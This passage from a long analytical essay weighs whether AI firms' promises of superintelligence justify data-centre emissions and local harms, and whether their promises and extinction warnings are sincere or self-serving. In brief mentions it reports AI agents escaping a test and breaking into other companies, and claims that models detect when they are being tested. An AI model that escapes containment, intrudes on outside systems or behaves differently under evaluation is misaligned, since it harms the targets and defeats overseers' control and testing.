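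Schmidt thought the world would miss its climate goals because it isn't organised to meet them, which is a different problem from a lack of intelligence. The AI Now Institute objects that his answer makes climate change look like a problem waiting for a technical silver bullet, and obscures the need for political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes. Andreessen unintentionally supports this objection when he writes in the manifesto that nuclear fission is already a silver bullet for virtually unlimited zero-emission energy, and that the United States could have built a thousand plants by 2000 but didn't. If he is right, the world has had a solution for decades and has declined to use it. A superintelligence might invent a better one, and people might decline to use that too. Schmidt's bet has a better chance if superintelligence makes clean energy so cheap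 that adopting it takes little organising.

Decisions justified by this argument can also make present efforts fail. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) reports that American utilities now cite data-centre demand as a key reason for missing climate targets and keeping coal plants open. Australia's Climate Change Authority weakened its recommended 2035 targets partly because of data centres. Google had aimed to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030, but they rose 18 per cent in 2025, its largest annual increase on record, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its electricity use rose 37 per cent.

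Most of the rise in Google's emissions came from manufacturing chips, servers and other hardware. Brandt points out in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that emissions from Google's own operations fell by 2 per cent, and that the company signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy. Google also pledged that AI's growth would not become "a rationale for lowering our environmental standards", which comes close to rejecting the argument that AI's promised benefits justify higher emissions now. But Axios observes that the company's benchmark has in effect moved from cutting total emissions to stopping them from rising even faster.

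### What carbon removal can teach

It is harder to show that the promise itself weakens present efforts, since Google would have had commercial reasons to build data centres anyway. Joshi compares AI with earlier promises such as carbon capture, carbon offsets and machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, but he doesn't test the comparison. Researchers have studied the same worry about carbon removal for years and call it mitigation deterrence. Governments that expect to remove carbon dioxide in 2060 may allow more emissions now, and if the machines never work at the scale needed, the extra carbon dioxide will stay in the atmosphere.

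In a 2020 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson of Lancaster University traced several decades of climate policy. They argued that a succession of promised technologies each came with a new way of setting targets and made delay easier to defend. Their account is plausible but hard to prove, because governments have many other reasons to delay and nobody can observe what they would have done without the promises.

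Experiments can isolate the effect of a promise, at least on opinions. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) told some of 984 American adults about carbon removal, then asked all of them about policies to cut emissions. People who read about removal in general, or about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, saw climate change as less of a threat, which reduced their support for cutting emissions. Reading about planting trees didn't have that effect. But in a German experiment by Christine Merk and colleagues (2016), people who were told about a different technological fix, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, spent more of their own money on offsetting emissions, perhaps because the idea alarmed them.

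So a promised fix can weaken support for present efforts, but it doesn't always, and a change in survey answers doesn't show that emissions changed. The promise of superintelligence could do more harm than the promise of carbon removal because it is harder to check. Engineers can measure how many tonnes a carbon removal plant captures and notice when it falls short, but superintelligence doesn't exist, so nobody can measure its results. The promise could also do less harm, because governments have included carbon removal in their official climate plans but have not so far relied on superintelligence for any emissions cuts.

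### Whether more computing brings superintelligence nearer

Some good evidence links data centres to superintelligence. Developers have improved their models for years partly by using more computing power, and Davidson doubted a runaway to superintelligence because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. More data centres would ease that shortage, but this evidence doesn't show how much each one would help.

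In an earlier post, "Three Observations", Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. With *I* for intelligence, *R* for resources and *k* for a constant,

$$I = k \log R$$

This means that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If gigawatts stand in for resources, going from one gigawatt to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. Going from ten to eleven adds only about a seventh as much, and going from 52 to 53, after a year of building a gigawatt a week, adds about one thirty-sixth. By Altman's rule, each new data centre brings superintelligence nearer by less than the one before it.

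Altman answers this in the same post by claiming that the value of intelligence to society rises even faster than exponentially as intelligence increases, so ever larger investments still pay. His conclusion follows mathematically from that claim. If value grew exactly exponentially with intelligence, it would grow as some fixed power of resources, and any faster growth would eventually outweigh the diminishing returns. But the case for the next gigawatt depends on the value of intelligence that nobody has built yet, which is far harder to measure than how a model improves with more computing.

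He also observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. A cancer cure that took ten billion dollars of computing this year would take one billion next year. That is an argument for waiting, unless the harm from delay outweighs the savings. It may well do so for cancer, which kills ten million people every year.

"Abundant Intelligence" argued for more computing so that nobody would have to choose between using it to cure cancer and using it to tutor children. A week later, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, which also needs computing. Altman admitted to some fear of everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed", meaning a stream of worthless videos that an AI has learned to make irresistible. Soon afterwards he reported that people were making far more videos than expected, many for very small audiences, and that OpenAI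 would somehow have to make money from them.

Videos could still help cure cancer indirectly by bringing in money for research. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman describes a flywheel in which the economic value of AI pays for more infrastructure, which supports more powerful AI. Most technologies develop this way, and sales of computer games helped pay for the chips that AI now runs on. But the flywheel makes *d* very hard to estimate for any particular building. An investor only needs to know whether the building will make money, but anyone justifying its emissions by the lives it will save needs to know how much of that money reaches research and how much sooner the research succeeds as a result.

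### What the climate claims rest on

Joshi, a climate and energy analyst, examined how well people support the promise that AI will help solve climate change. He searched the internet for prominent claims that AI would cut greenhouse gas emissions overall, and chose eight sources. Four came from Microsoft, one was Google's sustainability report, and one was a research article by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. The other two were chapters of a report by the International Energy Agency, which advises governments. In September and October 2025, he identified 154 claims of climate benefit in these sources and coded each by the type of AI involved and the strongest evidence cited for it.

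Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as systems that forecast the wind or search aerial photographs for rooftops suitable for solar panels. The other four concerned consumer generative AI, which produces text, images or video for the general public, as ChatGPT does, and all came from a 2023 Microsoft playbook. One was that an AI assistant lets programmers write code up to 55 per cent faster, which Microsoft listed under empowering the "sustainability workforce". Yet generative AI accounts for most of the expected growth in energy use. Joshi cites scenarios by Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

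The evidence was often weak. Of the claims, 26 per cent cited published academic papers, 29 per cent cited corporate publications, 8 per cent cited the media, campaign groups, other institutions or unpublished papers, and 36 per cent cited nothing. The IEA's source for a claim that AI had cut a cruise company's fuel use by 5 per cent was a website called Sailor Speaks, which names no human authors. Joshi had also traced an older Google claim, that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, to a 2021 BCG blog post that extrapolated from the firm's experience with clients. Google was still using the figure in advice to European policymakers in April 2025.

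Environmental groups including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Friends of the Earth U.S. and Stand.earth commissioned and published the study, and they presented it more strongly than the data allow. The headline of Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) calls 74 per cent of the claims "unproven". That figure includes every claim that didn't cite a published academic paper. Claims without such a citation can still be true, and Joshi himself acknowledges that many of the examples describe real, measured cuts. He chose the sources for their prominence, and half came from one company, so the percentages describe these eight documents rather than the whole industry. He also left out the mathematical models behind the largest estimates of AI's possible savings.

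His finding about types of AI is stronger, though it depends partly on his categories. He counted narrow generative systems, such as a chatbot trained only on climate science reports, as traditional. Google's own list for 2026 still fits his finding, because none of the nine products it credits with helping other people cut emissions is a chatbot. They include thermostats, route suggestions, a tool for timing traffic lights and Waymo's driverless cars.

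Google's executives use "AI" more broadly. Writing two months after Joshi's study appeared, Vahdat and colleagues use it to mean the "full stack" of leading models, chips and software, which Google develops as a single unit. They estimate that in 2024 five of Google's products helped others avoid 26 million tonnes of emissions, more than twice Google's own 11.5 million. A defender of Google could argue that chatbots and traffic-light tools share an infrastructure, so progress in one helps the other.

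That argument has some merit, since the same chips and researchers can serve both. But Google's estimate includes 6 million tonnes of emissions avoided by rooftop solar panels whose installers had used its mapping tool. Joshi points out that this counts everything the panels avoided, including what they would have avoided if the installers had inspected the roofs in person instead. Running the tool produced only about 1,000 tonnes of emissions, less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of Google's total. If the climate benefits come from tools this small, they don't justify gigawatts of computing. Whether such tools could deliver most of the promise without superintelligence is a larger question, but their success is no evidence that a chatbot's data centre will prevent as much carbon as it emits.

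Someone who expects superintelligence to fix the climate can accept all of Joshi's results, because they expect the savings to come from a future system and not from traffic lights or today's chatbots. But then companies can't cite the traffic lights as evidence for the promise either.

### People who did not agree

Schmidt was proposing a bet that put everyone's climate at risk. People living near a new data centre may also face higher electricity bills, strained water supplies and exhaust from gas turbines without having agreed to the bet. Anyone who defends these decisions by pointing to AI's promised benefits has to show that the benefits justify imposing these risks and harms on others.

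Economists often use the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners gain enough to fully compensate the losers, even if they never do. A cure for cancer would pass easily. But passing the test does little for a family whose well has run dry if OpenAI never compensates them. Andreessen partly answers this objection by citing William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technologies create, while the rest goes to society. If AI follows this pattern, people who lose at first may gain later as patients and customers. But the estimate is an average across society, which doesn't show who benefits, and some of them won't. For example, someone who breathes the exhaust in 2026 may die before the cure arrives.

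A vote or a decision by elected officials is a more reasonable standard than unanimous agreement, which would stop anyone from ever building a railway or a hospital. But the builders of data centres can't count on winning either one. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, cite polls in which most Americans oppose new data centres, and report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand are among the places that have temporarily halted construction. But they also describe much of the opposition as a moral panic about a vague thing called "AI", with posters that show everything from killer robots to the amount of water chatbots use. Some people may therefore be opposing something that nobody has proposed to build near them.

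The companies could help towns make an informed decision about whether to accept a data center by disclosing more. Altman has published the energy use of an average ChatGPT query, 0.34 watt-hours, which is about what an oven uses in a little over a second. Google has released a similar figure. But according to Joshi, Google, Microsoft and Meta don't disclose how much of their growing energy demand comes from AI. A town can't sensibly weigh a cancer cure against its water supply without knowing how much AI uses in total and how much of the data center's computing will go to cancer research.

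Companies would help more by preventing or compensating for the harm their data centres do than by explaining it. Vahdat and colleagues write that Google is committed to making sure its energy use doesn't affect people in the communities where it operates, and that it has signed a White House pledge to protect electricity customers. If Google keeps that commitment, it will have much less need to justify its data centres by what AI might achieve, because the neighbours will have less to object to. Emissions are harder to deal with this way because they also affect people far away. A farmer in Bangladesh whose fields flood can't vote on an American data centre, and a pledge to protect that utility's customers doesn't cover them.

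### The argument to end all other arguments

The AI Now Institute makes a broader charge, that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". In AI Now's view, AGI is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other means and end. The charge is about AGI, but it applies at least as well to superintelligence, because people promise more from it. The formula for expected lives saved shows why, since a benefit as large as an end to disease, poverty and climate change can outweigh any ordinary harm or expense, even when the chance of success is tiny.

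AI Now adds that people who sold technical fixes in the past had to explain how they would work, and complains that AGI's promoters say only that it will change everything. It worries that the same reasoning could be used to justify cutting public funding for science, since a government that expects AGI to make discoveries may see no need to pay scientists.

AI Now's evidence against AGI has held up less well. It relied on a survey from early 2025 in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but measured progress since then makes their confidence look less secure. It also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s to pursue general advances in AI and which, by AI Now's account, failed to meet its own goals. That is a fair warning about large promises, but the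 comparison is limited because the machines of the 1980s could not do a skilled programmer's work.

AI Now is right about the form of the argument but exaggerates its effect, since Thailand and New York State have evidently continued to debate other considerations. It is sometimes reasonable to let one consideration dominate. If ten gigawatts really would cure cancer, the cure should count for more than a minor dispute. The mistake is to treat the size of the benefit as evidence that a particular decision would bring it about.

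Taking the promised benefit seriously can also lead to conclusions that the companies wouldn't like. If curing cancer is important enough to override a town's objections to a data centre, it is presumably important enough to override OpenAI's plans for the computing power inside. Although Altman did not suggest it in "Abundant Intelligence", a government could require OpenAI to use its first ten gigawatts for cancer research and make no more videos until that research was finished.

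## Whether a promise that serves its makers is thereby suspect

Altman, who runs a company that sells AI, says AI may cure cancer. Andreessen says slowing AI down causes deaths, and he invests in companies that don't want to slow down. Suspicion is natural, but critics of the industry tend to treat three separate charges as one: that the promise is false, that the people who make it don't believe it, and that they benefit from making it.

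Suppose a salesman tells a homeowner that a heat pump will halve her bills. He earns a commission, so he gains from the promise whether or not it is true and whether or not he believes it. He may believe it and be right, or be wrong because he hasn't noticed the hole in her roof. He may even think he is lying and turn out to be right by accident. The commission shows only what he stood to gain. Her next few bills will show whether the promise was true, and what he says to friends may show whether he was sincere.

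The promise that superintelligence will solve humanity's most pressing problems can't yet be checked against results, and few outsiders have heard what its makers say about it in private. Critics therefore have much better evidence that the promise benefits its makers than that it is false or insincere, and it is tempting to treat the benefit as evidence of the other two.

### What a speaker's interest can show

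The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the structure, even though a daydream is an unreliable source for chemistry. Likewise, whether a superintelligence could design a drug for Alzheimer's depends on the disease and the machine, not on whether people at OpenAI make money from their work.

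The usual reply is that most people can't check the claim for themselves. They have to take somebody's word for it, and then it matters whose word it is. Bayes' theorem shows how much. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the promise is true, and *S* the event that somebody makes it:

$$\frac{P(H\mid S)}{P(\neg H\mid S)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(S\mid H)}{P(S\mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the probability that the speaker would make the promise if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Suppose a listener initially puts the odds of a cancer cure at one to four. An independent oncologist would predict a cure 80 per cent of the time if one were coming and 20 per cent of the time if not. Her fraction is four, so her prediction raises the listener's odds to evens. A chief executive who would predict a cure 95 per cent of the time in either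 case has a fraction of one, so the same prediction would leave the odds at one to four.

A speaker's interest can make a promise worthless as evidence, but it doesn't normally make the promise evidence of the opposite. The exception is when the speaker would have offered better evidence if the promise were true. A drug company with good trial results usually publishes them, so it is a bad sign if its chief executive offers only vague enthusiasm. Speakers can also be more credible when they speak against their own interest, which is why Google's report of its own rising emissions is easy to believe.

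The journalist Garrison Lovely took a similar view in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024, writing that "conflicts alone aren't discrediting" and that arguments should be judged on their merits. Lovely thought it was a good instinct to listen to informed people with no stake in the industry, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who stayed out of Big Tech. That helps with questions Bengio can study from outside, but less with what is happening inside Anthropic, where even METR could publish only part of what it saw.

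### Promises that help to bring themselves about

A promise can also change its own chances of coming true. This is a central idea in the sociology of expectations, which studies how beliefs about future technologies affect what people do now. One of the field's standard statements is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises it as arguing that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the technology more likely to arrive.

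The standard example is the microchip. In the 1960s Gordon Moore predicted that chips would keep growing more complex at a geometric rate. Manufacturers believed him and paid for the research needed to shrink them. The chips shrank, which gave everyone a reason to believe the prediction would keep holding. No manufacturer could safely ignore the prediction, because its competitors were acting on it.

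In ordinary English a promise creates an obligation, but sociologists use the word for any attractive picture of the future that leads people to act. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) describes a quarrel on Twitter in which the sociologist Jack Stilgoe complained of David Keith's "promise" that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, would be cheap and technically easy. Keith wasn't sure what promise he was supposed to have made. Altman's "maybe" about cancer creates no obligation, but it is a promise in the sociologists' sense and can raise money just as well as a binding one.

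A prophecy can fulfil itself only if money and belief can change the outcome it predicts. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, warn against the idea that any vision will come true if enough trusted people repeat it. They draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that some economic theories have little effect on markets, some make markets behave more as the theory describes, and some make them behave less so.

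The promise of superintelligence could do more than one of these. Belief in it attracts money for chips and researchers, much as belief in Moore's prediction did, and so makes superintelligence more likely to be built. Health services that expect a wave of new drugs may build more capacity to test them. But investor confidence doesn't affect how tumours respond to treatment. And if governments stopped funding scientists because they expected AI to make the discoveries, as AI Now fears, there might be nobody left to run the trials, and belief in the promise would have made it less likely to come true.

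A promise that raises money is slightly more likely to come true, since superintelligence can't solve any problems unless someone funds its development. But the need to raise money also gives listeners a reason to expect exaggeration. Pollock and Williams cite Geels and Smit, who argued that early forecasts for new technologies tend to be optimistic because innovators need to attract sponsors, even when the forecasters are neither ignorant nor short-sighted. According to Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when its usefulness is unproven and investors must keep paying, which is roughly the position of superintelligence.

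People who promise a technology have a reason not to exaggerate if somebody will remember what they said. Borup and colleagues point out that such people make themselves answerable for the technology later. Pollock and Williams doubt that this accountability works for long-range predictions, which may be so far ahead and depend on so many scientific unknowns that nobody can hold anyone responsible when they fail.

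### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes deep hype from ordinary hype, which rises around a product and collapses when the product disappoints. Deep hype relies on a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so it is nearly impossible to verify now and can keep attracting money for much longer. A company's promise to make insulin is narrow and can soon be tested by measuring patients' blood sugar, but a company that promises AGI can change what it means by AGI.

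The paper finds nine kinds of uncertainty that keep deep hype going. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Stories about technologies that don't exist yet fill these gaps. Belsunces Gonçalves calls them sociotechnical fictions, and people mistake them for knowledge because they come from scientists and engineers. Venture capitalists fund the stories because their business is betting on things that don't exist yet, and the money makes the stories more believable.

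The theory is most convincing on timing. Promoters can say AGI is imminent when they want governments to support it quickly and not regulate it, and decades away when they don't want to have to show results. The theory also makes sense of OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft to treat AGI as achieved once it can generate $100 billion in profit, which is a commercial definition rather than a scientific one.

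The theory is weaker on whether the promise is false. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction partly because it isn't technically feasible, and writes that deep hype often proceeds "without delivering tangible progress". But METR's time horizons grew several times longer in 2025 alone, so there has been some tangible progress. The theory is also hard to refute, which is a weakness when it is used to criticize promises for being unverifiable. Under the theory, predictions of paradise and extinction both feed the hype, and a near date creates urgency while a distant one avoids accountability.

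It also puts people with opposite aims into one political programme. Belsunces Gonçalves groups Andreessen, who opposes regulation, with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as "cyberlibertarians". Yudkowsky wants an international ban on building superintelligence, enforced by military strikes if necessary, which would require more government power than libertarians usually accept.

### A conspiracy theory, or a strategy for power

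Will Douglas Heaven (2025) makes a ruder comparison in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review in October. He calls a machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", and argues that AGI has more or less everything a conspiracy theory needs: a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a better future for those who uncover the hidden truth, and a hope of salvation. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed its admirers in the summer of 2025, many of them simply moved their predictions to later dates.

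Heaven gives an example from Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking and once spent time with an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two of the founders, the others concluded that every death must have been a kind of suicide.

Heaven concedes that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy and that some of the field's results are astonishing. The comparison fits people who treat every failure as a delay. It doesn't fit Lifland and Kokotajlo nearly as well, because they checked their own scenario against events and published its errors, which the immortals of Arizona did not do. Forecasters have also moved their dates earlier when the evidence changed, which suggests they are paying attention to it.

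The article has better evidence of insincerity, though not much. An unnamed senior executive at an AI company said that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away. If it were further off, the company couldn't recruit from Jane Street, a trading firm known for very high pay, and if it were any closer, there would be no point. One anonymous remark, possibly a joke, doesn't show that the whole industry is insincere, but it does describe how someone would choose a date if they cared more about recruitment than accuracy.

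James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, is more interested in power than in belief. His December 2025 essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the leading companies' forecasts "politics masked as predictions" and says the important question is "who benefits from making us believe" that AGI is coming. His account of how the belief works is close to the sociologists'. Investors pay because AGI seems near, researchers follow the funding, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI then run short of money and people. The companies keep the profits if the breakthroughs come, but the public may be left with the cost of the data centres if they don't.

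O'Sullivan observes that experts have been promising human-level AI in "a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. That is soon enough to justify spending but too distant for them to be blamed if they are wrong. This history is largely right, but some predicted dates have not been pushed back as they drew nearer. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent.

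O'Sullivan's evidence about motives comes mostly from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he came back, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and the board gave way. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit". The episode shows that the board couldn't control the company when its chief investor disagreed, but it is weaker evidence of what the employees believed. Some may have been protecting their shares, and others may have thought humanity safer with Altman in charge. Many probably had both reasons, and their belief could have been sincere even though it suited their financial interests.

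### Whether the warnings are advertising too

The companies also warn that superintelligence could kill everyone. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics think these warnings serve the firms as effectively as the promise does. Saying that a machine could end civilisation implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and its makers can then present themselves as the only people able to control it. The AI Now Institute argues that such warnings draw more attention to AI, encourage people to adopt it and strengthen the case for racing China. Emily Bender, in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), calls them part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that diverts attention from environmental damage and exploited workers.

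Kayser-Bril (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a new strategy, which is to make present harms look small beside an imaginary catastrophe. He notes that neither an American government document from 2016 nor a European one from 2021 listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, the president of the European Commission was repeating the companies' language about extinction, and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI law.

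That sequence fits Kayser-Bril's explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and politicians may have started to worry about powerful AI because they had just used it. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely and supposes that the executives saw that the story was effective and adopted it. He also notes that the nuclear industry, which has experience of catastrophe, has always played down its risks. That is odd if frightening the public about your own product is good business.

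The warnings also predate the profits. In 1951, when there were no AI products to sell, Alan Turing told a radio audience that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence did not mention extinction. The Obsolete Newsletter infers that the warnings became less useful to him, or more awkward, as OpenAI came closer to making money.

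The heads of larger companies have mostly dismissed the danger. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company's value had risen about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, compared AI to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg reportedly invited Elon Musk over in 2014 to ask him to stop frightening people, because lawmakers might get the wrong idea about companies like Facebook. These men know how to sell things, and they evidently didn't think fear of extinction would help them sell.

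Altman may still be an exception. A reader of Lovely's article objected that somebody could use fear to win support for a new safety-minded lab, then stop appealing to fear once profit became the better argument. Lovely largely agreed, and thought that OpenAI had probably gained more from the fear than anyone else. But he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015, so the early warning could have been both sincere and useful.

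Warnings that ask for restraint are harder to explain as advertising if the restraint would hurt those asking for it. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed binding safety rules on them. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter about slowing down AI development. In wording that Fortune (2026) calls careful and slightly vague, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the complaint that the companies were asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves.

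The signatories can fairly answer that one laboratory stopping alone would mainly help its rivals, so wanting a rule that binds everyone is consistent with being afraid. But asking for tools commits nobody to using them, so the signatories gave up very little by signing the letter.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused the AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

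He had reason to add that, because his prediction could be used in a pitch to investors if the sentence ended differently. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him as predicting "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight".

His finances suggest that he meant it as a warning. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had some financial interest, since he owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But if he had wanted to profit from Anthropic's valuation, he would probably have stayed another two months.

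Coxon's colleagues also supported him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Neither remark seems likely to have helped Anthropic sell its products.

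This is good evidence that Coxon and some of his colleagues are sincere. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because sincere people with access to the same models still disagree about the danger. The size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that they are right. His post had more than 115 million views, whereas Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was largely due to the public's new hostility to data centres, and cites what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

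If the warning was advertising, it was bad advertising. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that people outside the laboratories increasingly react to a 10 per cent risk of extinction as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave them those odds just before take-off. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. A warning can make investors more excited and legislators more hostile at the same time, but a company would be taking quite a chance by counting on the first effect to be larger.

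### Telling a reason from a pretext

A pretext is a reason someone gives for a decision they would have made anyway. Three questions help detect one. Does the promise or warning specify a mechanism, a date and a result that would show it had failed? Does the speaker accept conclusions that go against their own interests? Would the decision change if the promise failed? These questions don't settle whether a claim is true, and they are fair only if critics and safety advocates have to answer them too, not only companies. O'Sullivan, OpenAI and Coxon are examples.

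OpenAI does badly on the first question. Altman has said how much computing might lead to a cancer cure, but not how it would do so. His September 2024 forecast of superintelligence in a "few thousand days" points to late 2032 if a few means three, though he allowed that it could take longer. An accountant could check the $100 billion in profit, but that figure doesn't measure progress on cancer.

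Coxon describes a mechanism in which AI starts to improve itself while competition tempts companies to skip steps in overseeing it. He also gives a date, but he says only that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, so he won't have been wrong if everyone is still alive in 2031. His claim that models can now detect when somebody is testing them is much easier to check. O'Sullivan explains clearly how talk of inevitability attracts money and discourages regulation, but he doesn't say what would prove him wrong. He calls it theatre when a company hires safety researchers, but he would presumably call the company reckless for not hiring them.

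Coxon acted most clearly against his own interest. Besides giving up the shares, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, an awkward admission for someone resigning over safety. OpenAI's record is mixed. It fought the California bill, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), it paused its own model training in July 2026 after its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into at least two other companies. Altman said that the breach had forced the pause, so the restraint was fairly involuntary. He then said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, a statement that would carry more weight if OpenAI slowed down while a rival did not.

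O'Sullivan, a lecturer in a school of English, loses little by concluding that technology executives have too much power. But he also criticises universities for chasing the industry's money, and he grants that abstract work on superintelligence clarified real questions about control. He suggests international limits on the most dangerous AI research, which Coxon would probably welcome.

The last question needs care because people can have two good reasons for the same decision. Even if ten gigawatts of computing produced no cure for cancer, OpenAI would very likely keep building, because Altman also expects the computing to bring in revenue. He may sincerely want the cure, but his decision doesn't depend on it, so anyone who has to live beside the data centre should ask whether the revenue alone is a good enough reason. Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic, however, seems to depend on his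 stated reason. If Anthropic had been able to show that it knew how to control a superintelligence, he would have had little cause to leave before he received his shares.

O'Sullivan says that his proposals, such as giving workers a say in how algorithms manage them, don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He is right about warehouse workers, because algorithms already time their breaks. But he also complains that governments spend too much effort on hypothetical future systems, and that complaint should depend on how hypothetical those systems are. If AI does replace the best human researchers in 2027, a government that set up a task force on extreme risks in 2023 will seem to have started late.

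## Which pressing problems more intelligence could solve

The second premise of the argument from the promise is that superintelligence would solve the problem. Testing it requires finding out what limits progress on each problem, because knowing who gains from the promise doesn't settle whether it is true. Superintelligence should help a great deal where good ideas are lacking, but it may help much less where the shortage is of patients for trials, power lines, or money for poor people.

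### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. He borrows the term "marginal return" from economics and treats intelligence as an input. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little from another pilot.

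He names five factors that can limit what more intelligence achieves. The outside world moves at its own speed, so a cell culture takes days no matter how intelligent the researcher is. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might not help them much except by speeding up the building of a bigger accelerator. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. People impose limits through laws, habits and politics, which is partly why nuclear power and supersonic flight have achieved less than their engineering allowed. Finally, the laws of physics constrain any intelligence.

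Missing data, chaos and physics mainly limit which problems AI could solve. Slow experiments limit how soon it could solve them, and human constraints limit how fully the solutions are put into practice and shared. Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, as AI builds new instruments or learns from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. He therefore rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

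His case for a tenfold speed-up in biology depends on a few discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines, better microscopes and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that about one arrives each year and that together they drive more than half of the field's progress. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

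CRISPR also shows how hard it is to measure returns to intelligence. Biologists didn't work out what it was for until around 2005, when they noticed that parts of it matched the DNA of viruses. They could notice this only because other people had sequenced many viruses by then. A cleverer biologist would have had little to compare it with in 1990, but could probably have saved several years in 2005. Amodei calls his tenfold figure a guess, and this example fits a threefold speed-up about as well.

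### A drug programme with the thinking removed

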